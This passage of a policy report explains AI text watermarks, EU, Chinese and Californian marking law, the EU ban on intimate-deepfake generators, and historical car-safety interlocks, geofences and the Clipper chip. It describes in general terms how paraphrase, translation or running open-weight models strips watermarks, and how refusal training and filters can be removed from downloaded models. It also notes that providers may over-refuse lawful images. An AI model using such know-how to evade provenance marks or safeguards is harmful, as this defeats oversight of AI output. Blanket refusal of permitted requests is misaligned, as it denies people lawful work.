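The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose the detector finds 130 green words out of 200, with γ = 0.5. An unmarked text would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. So z = 30 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 words are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score that high.

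Editing weakens the mark gradually. Each word's green list depends on the word before it, so changing 20 scattered words in the 200-word text would reset up to 40 of the detector's checks to chance. That would leave about 124 green words and a z-score of 3.4. Changing 50 words would reduce the z-score to 2.1, and a complete rewrite would remove the mark.

### What Google and Anthropic use now

The bonus for green words slightly changes which words the model tends to use. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, can avoid this. It draws several candidates for the next word using the model's own probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number for each candidate, and runs the candidates through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector recalculates the numbers for the whole passage and averages them.

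A simplified version with one round shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose the key gives each word a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the model draws two different candidates. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them has a 1, so 75% of winning words have a 1 instead of 50%. If the model draws the same word twice, that word wins whatever its number, so the draw leaves no trace. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", which can only continue with "Mathematica".

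Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of it, and has since extended it to older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Users cannot turn it off. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but only approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can check text for the watermark.

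### The duties in the EU, China and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, and applies to foreign providers whose systems people use in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

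The duty applied at once to systems launched on or after 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, gave older systems until 2 December 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extra time does not apply to the Act's other transparency duties. Article 50(4), for example, requires anyone who deploys a system to make a deepfake to disclose that the deepfake is artificial.

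Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required a visible label on content that might mislead the public, and metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must keep a record for at least six months.

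California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. According to the National Law Review, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's date. The amendment also extended the law to large platforms, camera makers and websites that offer model weights for download. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarises the rule for those websites as a ban on distributing systems that don't comply, and gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

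| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Content that might mislead the public | Provider must offer the option |
| Start for providers | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
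| Duties on others | Those who deploy a system must disclose deepfakes | Platforms must check for marks | Large platforms must check for marks from January 2027; new cameras must offer them from January 2028 |

### Blocks on intimate imagery

The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

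The ban on sexual deepfakes was added late to a law meant to simplify the AI Act. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and users flooded X with sexualised deepfakes of women and girls (Tech Policy Press, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to hold up the whole amendment unless it included a ban.

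The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), prohibits selling or launching a system intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get banned images from it without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. A company that sells a capable image generator therefore needs a built-in block, although the company can choose its design.

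The explanatory notes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list measures that could count. They come into play at different stages:

1. **Before training,** the developer removes harmful images from the data.
2. **During training,** it teaches the model to refuse certain requests.
3. **When a request arrives,** a filter checks the wording and any uploaded picture.
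4. **After generation,** a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, examines the result before the user sees it.
5. **During operation,** the provider looks for patterns of abuse, restricts accounts and responds to complaints.

The law doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so regulators will have to decide how many failures are too many. Its operative text requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the notes also accept measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood. Testing a block is also legally awkward, because a successful attack on it produces illegal material. For child abuse material, the notes allow testing where national law provides a defence, so what a tester may do could vary by country.

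Blocks can also stop lawful images. The ban exempts consensual images, non-realistic art and legitimate medical uses, but a general image generator cannot easily confirm that the person in a photograph consented. Refusing every such request is cheaper and safer for the provider, even though the law does not require it.

### How many generators mark their images

The best count of how many image generators mark their output predates the duty to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used generators, making at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then inspected the images' metadata and ran the available detection tools.

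Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark, though several marked only some images. Developers running their own models were much more likely to use one than companies building on someone else's model.

| Type of system | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Developer runs its own model | 8 of 10 |
| App built on a named model from another company | 6 of 15 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
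| App that presents another developer's model under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

Twelve of the 19 relied on metadata, which is easy to remove. Only nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on the deepfake, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription. These figures may miss some invisible watermarks, since the researchers could check only for those with a public detector. They also date from before the law applied, so they show how much providers had to change, not how many now comply.

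Marks often disappeared between the original developer and the final app, and only three of the 40 providers outside the Hugging Face group were based in the EU. This matters for enforcement because a regulator can easily check a few large developers but will struggle to find and fine dozens of small foreign apps.

### How well text marks work

Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on quality, but outsiders cannot test this because the company has not released matching outputs with and without the mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) instead tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used 500 general prompts and 364 programming problems, with ten answers to each problem, and the detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text.

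| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Correct code without the mark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct code with the mark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Detector's score for separating marked from unmarked code (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

For prose, the watermark made no more difference than running the same model twice with different random numbers. On code, it lowered Llama's accuracy by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's. The detector could barely recognise marked code, because code leaves little choice of words and most of the programs were short. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

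These results suggest that the complaint about quality is exaggerated and the legal problem is larger than it seemed. Article 50(2) has no exception for code, but this kind of watermark can hardly make code detectable. The experiment used a simple detector, and a company's own detector may do better, particularly on longer passages.

Nemecek and colleagues' review of earlier research found that text watermarks usually survive light editing but not translation, and that paraphrasing with another model greatly weakens them. A theoretical result shows that anyone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't make the text worse. Required marks therefore work best on people who don't try to hide where their text came from.

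### Why companies resisted less

About 190 organisations signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. There was no comparable sign-up for location checks on chips, which the semiconductor industry's trade association opposed for more than a year. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company supports marking, since the legal duty applies either way. Still, several differences help to explain the contrast.

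A mark doesn't limit how large a model a developer can train or which customers it can serve. It also adds little overhead. Anthropic says its watermark uses no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. Google had already put watermarks in Gemini two years before the EU required them, whereas usage licences built into chips are still being researched.

Requiring every provider to mark its output also reduces the competitive risk of doing so. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that providers want to offer customers content without signs of its artificial origin, so a company that marks its output voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't. Large developers also have their own reason to want marks. Models can deteriorate when trained on AI-generated material, and marks help developers filter it out.

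The block on intimate imagery had a different political advantage, because the imagery had visible victims and few respectable people defended the banned product. The law also spares general image generators that have adequate safeguards, so their makers could keep selling them.

Much of the opposition to text marks came from users. After Anthropic's announcement, some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The EU's rule also affected people outside Europe, because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

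### Open-weight models

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls how it picks words. SynthID-Text adds its watermark at that stage and doesn't change the weights, so a user can avoid the watermark by running the model with ordinary software. Even on Anthropic's own service, text from several older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

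Article 50 covers open-source systems, but its duties fall on the provider of the finished app or website, not the developer of the model inside it. California's rule applies closer to the developer, at the sites where people download AI systems. It may at least keep systems that don't mark their output off large, law-abiding sites.

Users can also remove or avoid blocks when they run a downloaded model. The effects of cleaned training data and refusal training remain in the weights, but a skilled user can retrain the model to undo them. Filters on requests and results run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy works without them. The EU's ban partly accounts for this. Its test excludes abuse that needs significant technical modification, and its notes say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. Open-weight developers still don't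 know how much modification counts as significant.

### Anonymous speech

Some users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and the published SynthID-Text method supports this, because its detector returns only a score. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matched. Nobody outside the provider could tell this from the text. Only an independent audit of the keys could show whether a provider does this, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

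China requires a reference number in the metadata of each AI-generated file, and a provider that keeps its logs could match that number to an account. A later section covers state access to private data more broadly.

### False accusations

A watermark can show that a model processed a text, but not who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by staff could carry an AI mark because they used Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, while a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. People who use Claude to translate their writing are therefore more likely to have their own work marked as AI output than people who use it to correct their spelling.

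Detectors also make chance errors. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written and marked, and its detector performs like the one Nemecek and colleagues tested on 400-token passages. It would catch about 57 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so roughly one accusation in seven would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more marked essays.

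Each provider also has its own key, so a thorough check means running many detectors. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays, such an essay would have an 18% chance of being flagged by at least one. Anthropic and Google have not published error rates for their detectors in everyday use. OpenAI built a text watermark but declined to release it in 2024, partly because even a low error rate would produce many false accusations if the detector were widely used. Anyone who wants to challenge a result today has to rely on the company that produced it, because only that company has the key.

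## Mandated devices in vehicles: the autonomy objection

Since the 1970s, governments have required or planned to require devices in cars that stop the engine from starting, push back against the accelerator or detect whether the driver is drunk. These devices usually constrain private people in their own cars, so the disputes have been more about personal freedom than about trade secrets or foreign governments.

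### The objection

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may pull the person back, because nobody wants to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the person knows it, Mill thought others could warn the person but not restrain them. The person may have a good reason to cross, and will be the one who suffers if the bridge gives way.

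A device that overrules its user applies to everybody, regardless of that limit. Police usually need some ground for suspicion before they stop a driver. A breath sensor in every car would test all drivers before every trip, including people who have never had a drink, and they would have to pass before using their own property. The device also can't allow for justified exceptions. A woman fleeing an attacker may have had three glasses of wine. A court could later excuse her for driving, but the sensor measures only alcohol and would stop her from driving when she most needs the car.

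The autonomy objection is much stronger against devices that protect the user than against those that protect other people. Mill's principle allows the state to stop a drunk driver, who endangers everyone on the road, but a seat belt mainly protects its wearer. The distinction is not sharp, since an unbelted passenger can crush the person in front and the public pays many hospital bills. But nearly every private risk burdens someone else in some way, so if such burdens were enough to justify coercion, Mill's principle would rule out very little of it.

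Even when the aim is to protect others, the principle justifies stopping only dangerous drivers. A false reading can restrict a driver who poses no danger, so a device's error rate is a moral matter as well as a technical one. It also matters whether the device prevents an act or only advises against it, because a driver can ignore mistaken advice.

| Device | Whom it mainly protects | What it does | Who gets it |
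|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock (US, 1974 models) | The wearer | Prevents starting | Nearly all buyers of new cars |
| Alcohol interlock | Other people and the driver | Prevents starting | Mostly convicted drivers |
| Intelligent speed assistance (EU) | Other people and the driver | Warns or resists, with an override | All buyers of new cars |
| Impaired-driving detection (US, planned) | Other people and the driver | Would prevent or limit driving | All buyers of new cars |

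### The seat-belt interlock

American cars had seat belts long before most Americans wore them. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), only 12% to 15% of people used their belts in the early 1970s, and no law required them to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the country's vehicle standards, preferred air bags and belts that fastened automatically, but these were at an early stage and unpopular. In 1972 it let manufacturers install a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by fastening the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it stayed pulled out.

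The interlock was meant to defeat those tricks. From 15 August 1973, a new car without automatic protection would start only if the people in front had sat down first and then buckled their belts or pulled them out (four inches, according to the Transportation Research Board). NHTSA intended the rule as a stopgap until automatic systems were ready.

Carmakers had only about six months to prepare, and many cars had faults. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes weight sensors that mistook a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger. The cars had a bypass button for when the interlock failed, but sometimes the button failed too.

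For a large government-funded study of the results, observers stood at junctions in 19 cities and looked into nearly 30,000 cars of the 1974 model year (Westefeld and Phillips, *Safety Belt Interlock System*, 1975). In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in these cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts, but by the autumn the share had fallen to 41%. In 1973 models, which had only the light and buzzer, the share stayed between about 3% and 6%.

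Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers helped explain the decline. A third said someone had disconnected the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got round it at least some of the time, for instance by buckling the belt behind their backs. Drivers disliked the interlock by 59% to 36%, and even among those who usually wore both belts, 41% were against it.

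Drivers had practical objections as well as principled ones. They most often defeated the system because they found the belt uncomfortable, unnecessary on short trips or a nuisance to use, although some simply resented it. Fewer than a third rated the shoulder belt comfortable. Nearly one in five reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and about half of those drivers were still driving with the fault unrepaired.

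Angry drivers wrote to Congress, which acted within 15 months of the rule taking effect. A law of 27 October 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also let owners and dealers remove the interlocks already installed.

Congress may have been right to ban the starter lock but wrong to ban the continuous seat-belt warning along with it. As manufacturers changed over, they briefly sold 1975 cars that had the starter lock disconnected but kept a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver sat down and then buckled up. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) compared these cars with others of the same year.

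| System in the car when sold | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Drivers who said the system had been disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No working warning system | 24% | Not applicable |

The continuous buzzer did better than the interlock, partly because fewer people tampered with it. Buyers did not choose between the two systems, since which one a car had depended largely on when it was built. The answers relied on drivers' memories, but observers had also seen some of the same drivers on the road and found a similar gap, 65% with the buzzer against 50% with the interlock. Still, few drivers had continuous buzzers, and the interlock cars were on average a month older.

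The interlock increased belt use, even after many people had disconnected it. In June 1975, 35% of people in 1974 cars wore both belts, compared with 3% in 1973 cars, though the newer cars also had a more convenient one-piece belt. The interlock failed politically because it forced millions of people to wear belts when few did so by choice and no law required it.

### What raised belt use later

Seat belt use rose after states made it compulsory. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a rule phasing in air bags and automatic belts, but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by 1989. Too few states met the deadline, but the laws spread quickly. The Transportation Research Board reports that observed use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s, and attributes most of the increase to these laws and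 to well-publicised enforcement.

Seat belt use was 91.3% in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). It was 91.9% in states where police can stop a car solely because someone is unbelted and 88.7% in other states, a difference small enough that it may be partly due to chance.

A seat belt law is also coercive, and Mill would have objected to it. But it leaves the decision to the driver, who can move the car across a yard unbelted with only a tiny risk of a fine. It also applied to old cars at once, whereas the interlock affected only people who bought new ones.

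Ford later introduced a milder device, a chime and flashing light that came on intermittently for up to five minutes. In a study at two places in Oklahoma, 76% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 71% in similar Fords without it. The Transportation Research Board commissioned interviews about a lock that would keep an unbelted driver from putting the car in gear. More than 85% of the people interviewed thought it would work, but fewer than half found it acceptable. The board concluded that a device must be intrusive enough to make people act but tolerable enough that they don't disable it or vote it out.

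In 2012 Congress lifted the limit on buzzers. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock, although manufacturers may now use one to meet a standard. In January 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring front-seat warnings that last until the occupant buckles up. These warnings are similar to the system that had performed best 50 years earlier.

### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

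An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath before the engine can start and again during the drive. If the driver fails a test on the road, the device records the failure and may set off the horn or lights, but it does not cut the engine, since that could cause a crash. Most drivers who have an interlock got it through a court or licensing authority after a drunk-driving conviction.

Alcohol interlocks reduce repeat offending while they are in the car. Beck and colleagues (1999) ran a randomised trial in Maryland with 1,387 people who had several alcohol-related driving offences. In the first year, 2.4% of those assigned to the interlock programme committed another such offence, compared with 6.7% of the rest. Elder and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that re-arrests typically fell by about two-thirds while the device was installed. After it was removed, offenders were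 re-arrested about as often as those who had never had an interlock, so the device had prevented drunk driving without changing their drinking habits.

Treatment may help the interlock's benefit last. In Florida, offenders who repeatedly fail the breath test must attend treatment while the interlock is fitted. Voas and colleagues (2016) found about a third fewer repeat offences after removal among those who attended treatment than among comparable offenders. Offenders were not randomly assigned to treatment, so this estimate is less reliable than the Maryland result.

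The autonomy objection has little force here. These drivers have endangered other people and a court has heard their case, so requiring the device does not treat innocent people as suspects. Many would otherwise have lost their licences, and for them the interlock restores some freedom. But its reach is limited, because offenders can often accept the suspension instead and may then drive illegally without an interlock.

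### Intelligent speed assistance

The European Union chose a weaker device, intelligent speed assistance, for a much larger group of drivers. It reads the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it. It has been compulsory in newly approved car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

The manufacturer can choose a warning light followed by a sound, a light followed by a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic slowing. The driver can always go faster by pressing the pedal harder, and can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Some carmakers provide a shortcut button for switching it off quickly.

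The main trials tested systems stronger than the beep that EU law accepts. In a British study led by researchers at the University of Leeds, 79 people each drove an equipped car for about six months. During the middle four months, the car would not accelerate past the speed limit unless the driver overrode the system. Lai and Carsten (2012) report that this sharply reduced speeding. But drivers tended to override the system on the roads where it was most needed, and the drivers whose safety would have improved most with it overrode it most.

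Researchers in the same programme used a model to predict that fitting speed assistance to every car would reduce injury crashes by about 3% if the system only advised drivers, 12% if they could override it and 29% if they could not. These predictions suggest that the EU gave up most of the possible benefit in return for a device that drivers would tolerate.

Public opinion partly supports that choice. In a 2024 survey of American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an industry-funded research group, more than 60% said a warning would be acceptable. Only about half said the same of a car that made the pedal harder to press or prevented speeding. An override also protects drivers from the system's mistakes, such as reading a sign meant for a side road.

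Requiring a device is easier to defend when the requirement applies only to people who have abused their freedom. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order speed limiters for drivers convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 miles an hour, a measure modeled on the alcohol interlock.

### The American mandate for impaired-driving detection

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, signed on 15 November 2021, would require every new passenger car to have a device that prevents impaired driving. The technology must "passively" detect impairment, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the occupants, so a breathalyzer that the driver has to blow into would not qualify. It may monitor how the person drives, check whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle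 operation".

Congress gave the Transportation Secretary three years, until 15 November 2024, to issue the standard. NHTSA published an early request for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000, but it had not proposed a rule by the deadline. The law allows up to three more years if the department cannot yet write a standard that meets the ordinary legal tests for vehicle rules, and it requires an annual report explaining the delay.

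The latest of these, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Breath and touch sensors are still in development, and cameras that watch the driver's eyes are mostly designed to detect drowsiness or distraction. NHTSA also needs an objective test that manufacturers can use to check in advance whether a car will pass, and it has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. It also hasn't settled what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could kill someone.

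#### How many sober drivers it might stop

Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. If that rate applied separately to every trip, the figure would be higher still:

227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million errors

Nearly all of the detector's errors would affect sober people, because so few trips involve drunk drivers. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch almost all of them, but it would also stop about 227 million sober trips, so nearly two in three interventions would be mistakes. It would have to clear sober drivers about 99.994% of the time for fewer than one in ten interventions to be a mistake. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close even to 99.9%.

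The possible benefit is also very large. Crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, and the Act's findings cite an estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. NHTSA values a life at about $14.1 million when it calculates the cost of crashes. On that basis, the 227 million wrongful stops would have to cost drivers an average of about $580 each to outweigh the lives saved. Most would cost much less, though the calculation omits the price of the equipment and assumes that every car has it.

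A cost-benefit comparison could therefore favour a detector that most people would find intolerable. The objection is that a sober person should not have to give up a trip to increase the overall benefit, and a few of those trips will be to hospital. An override such as a second test might meet much of this objection, but drunk drivers would try to use it too. In The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), the motoring journalist Lauren Fix asks whether a sober driver could override a false reading and how quickly, which NHTSA has not yet answered.

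#### The "kill switch" claim

Many people online believe that from 2027 the government or the police will be able to switch off any new car remotely. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* covers one widely shared example. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's (2026) *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* both reject the claim.

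The statute supports them, because Section 24220 does not give any official the power to stop a car or require a connection over which anyone could send a command to stop it. The system in the car would detect impairment and respond to it. Fix opposes the mandate but also says that it does not create a universal remote control for the police or the federal government.

The date is also wrong. Carmakers would have two to three years to comply after NHTSA issued a final rule. If the agency used its whole extension and issued the rule in November 2027, the requirement would take effect between November 2029 and November 2030.

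The claim has some basis, because the law calls for a car that can prevent its owner from driving. The law doesn't require remote access, but it doesn't clearly forbid it either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* notes that the statute contains few details and leaves many practical matters to the rule. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it still has to resolve. A sentence in the rule barring outside commands and requiring the readings to stay inside the car would address the fear better than repeatedly correcting the claim.

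#### Attempts to repeal it

Republicans in Congress have tried to remove the mandate since it became law. Soha's *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*, a Vietnamese report based on one in Car and Driver, says that in early 2026 the House rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off the mandate's funding. Massie argues that the device would infringe civil liberties, and he also co-sponsors a repeal bill. The carmakers' main trade group has focused on reliability, warning that even occasional false readings would hinder law-abiding drivers.

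In October 2026, the government's regulatory agenda still listed the rule as not yet formally proposed. Congress will have another chance to change the mandate when it replaces the 2021 infrastructure law. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a replacement bill in May and that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, does not intend to start over.

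Some supporters have learned from the seat-belt interlock. Stephanie Manning of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, who co-chaired a technical group on the rule, told Streetsblog USA (2024) that the big question was how to phase the technology in so that the public would accept it. The long delay may help her cause, because requiring a faulty detector by the original deadline could have provoked a backlash like the one against the interlock in 1974.

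### DJI's withdrawn no-fly zones

A maker can also withdraw a limit that no law requires. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began adding geofences in 2013, although American law did not require them. The software compared the drone's position with a map and stopped the drone from taking off or flying in certain areas, such as around airports.

In January 2025 DJI removed the blocks in the United States. Its app now marks most of those areas as warning zones, using Federal Aviation Administration data, and the pilot can dismiss the warning and keep flying. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

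DJI said the change returned control to operators, who bear the final responsibility. It also argued that the authorities could now enforce the rules themselves, because American regulations require most drones to broadcast their identity and position. Under the old system, a fire crew or a licensed inspector with permission to fly near an airport still had to get DJI to unlock the drone, which could take time during an emergency.

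Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision. He feared it would matter most for pilots who did not know the airspace rules. A warning does less than a block to stop a careless beginner. The announcement came days after a drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, although DJI said it had planned the change long before.

Like Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, the no-fly zones lasted only as long as the company wanted them, because regulators had never required them.

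### When the constrained party is a company

Mill was defending individuals, and his argument doesn't apply easily to corporations. A company has no private life or conscience to respect, and governments have long required factories to put guards on their machines. An AI developer or data-centre operator that objects to a built-in control therefore needs another argument, such as cost, secrecy or harm to its customers. Individuals can still make the personal objection if they run an open-weight model at home or subscribe to a service whose controls affect their own work.

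Employers already limit the speed of their vehicles with much less controversy. The EU has required speed limiters on heavy lorries since the 1990s, and many large American haulage firms install them by choice. New York City began fitting its own vehicles with speed assistance in 2022, with a button that lets the driver override the limit for 15 seconds. An evaluation by the federal Volpe Center found that the time drivers spent well above the limit fell by about 64%. The drivers were employees in the city's vehicles, so they had less claim than private owners to decide for themselves and less chance to disconnect the device.

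Companies also resist mandates differently from drivers. The seat-belt interlock annoyed millions of voters daily, and Congress abolished it. Manufacturers more often ask for more time to comply. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that in November 2026 the agency gave large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a standard for automatic braking, because of doubt about whether the cars could comply. The Chip Security Act has so far likewise been given longer deadlines and softer duties rather than being defeated.

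The warning about immature technology does apply to AI controls. Truck drivers told regulators that automatic brakes had reacted to the shadow of an overpass, and NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks. A faulty usage licence could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Unlike a stranded driver, a company can plan for this with backup suppliers and contracts, but its own customers may be no better prepared than the driver.

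The disconnection figures are a poorer guide to how firms would respond to controls on AI chips. A third of drivers had the interlock disabled, but doing so was quick and carried little risk of punishment. A firm with 10,000 chips can hire specialists and use one successful bypass on every chip, so it may be able to defeat a much stronger control. But it also has more to lose than a driver, including its export licences and supply of new chips, and any employee involved could report it.

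The alcohol interlock is probably the closest model for chips. Drivers accept it most readily when they would otherwise lose their licence, and a location check would offer foreign buyers a similar bargain if it let them buy chips that export rules otherwise deny them. But the Maryland and Florida results suggest that if the check only blocks diversion and leaves smuggling profitable, smuggling is likely to resume when the check ends.

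## Built-in access for the state: the privacy and security objection

Unlike the seat-belt interlock, some built-in controls pass information to the authorities or accept outside commands. These controls face two further objections, which people often treat as one.

The privacy objection is that a control reveals private facts to the state. A wiretap system that nobody could hack would still let the police listen to private calls. The security objection, usually called the backdoor objection, is that attackers can use any way in that officials can use, however honest the officials are. A switch that only turns a chip off reveals nothing about the owner, but a hostile state that gained control of the switch could stop a hospital's computers.

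The privacy objection also concerns future governments, because equipment can outlast the government that installs it. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, told the US Senate in 1996 that the wrong infrastructure could let a future government "watch every move anyone makes to oppose it". Jarvis and Martin quote him in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, their history of the dispute over the Clipper chip, the device that opponents of AI chip controls mention most often.

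### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted its calls so that only the phone at the other end could decode them. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and eavesdropping agency, hurriedly planned an alternative, and that officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. This was the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly but gave the government a copy of the key.

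The Clinton administration announced the chip on 16 April 1993 as part of a voluntary programme (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993), so the control was built in but not mandatory. The government promised to buy several thousand of the devices. It also had leverage over exporters, because American law treated encryption as a munition and products with the chip could get export licences that other strong encryption could not.

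Dorothy Denning, an outside reviewer of the system, and Miles Smid, who managed the programme, explain the details (Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*). Two steps came before the sale:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number, a secret unit key that no other chip had, and a family key that all the chips shared.
2. A computer split the unit key into two components. One went to each of two escrow agents, organisations that kept the components in case the police needed them. The agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury.

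Three more took place during a call:

3. The two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number for that call only.
4. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting alterations, then encrypted the whole bundle with the family key. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field.
5. The chip sent this field with the encrypted call. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum.

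The last three applied only if the police were tapping the line:

6. The police used the family key to open the outer layer of the field, which showed them the serial number.
7. They presented proof of their legal authority to both agents, who released the two components.
8. A special processor combined the components into the unit key, used that to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.

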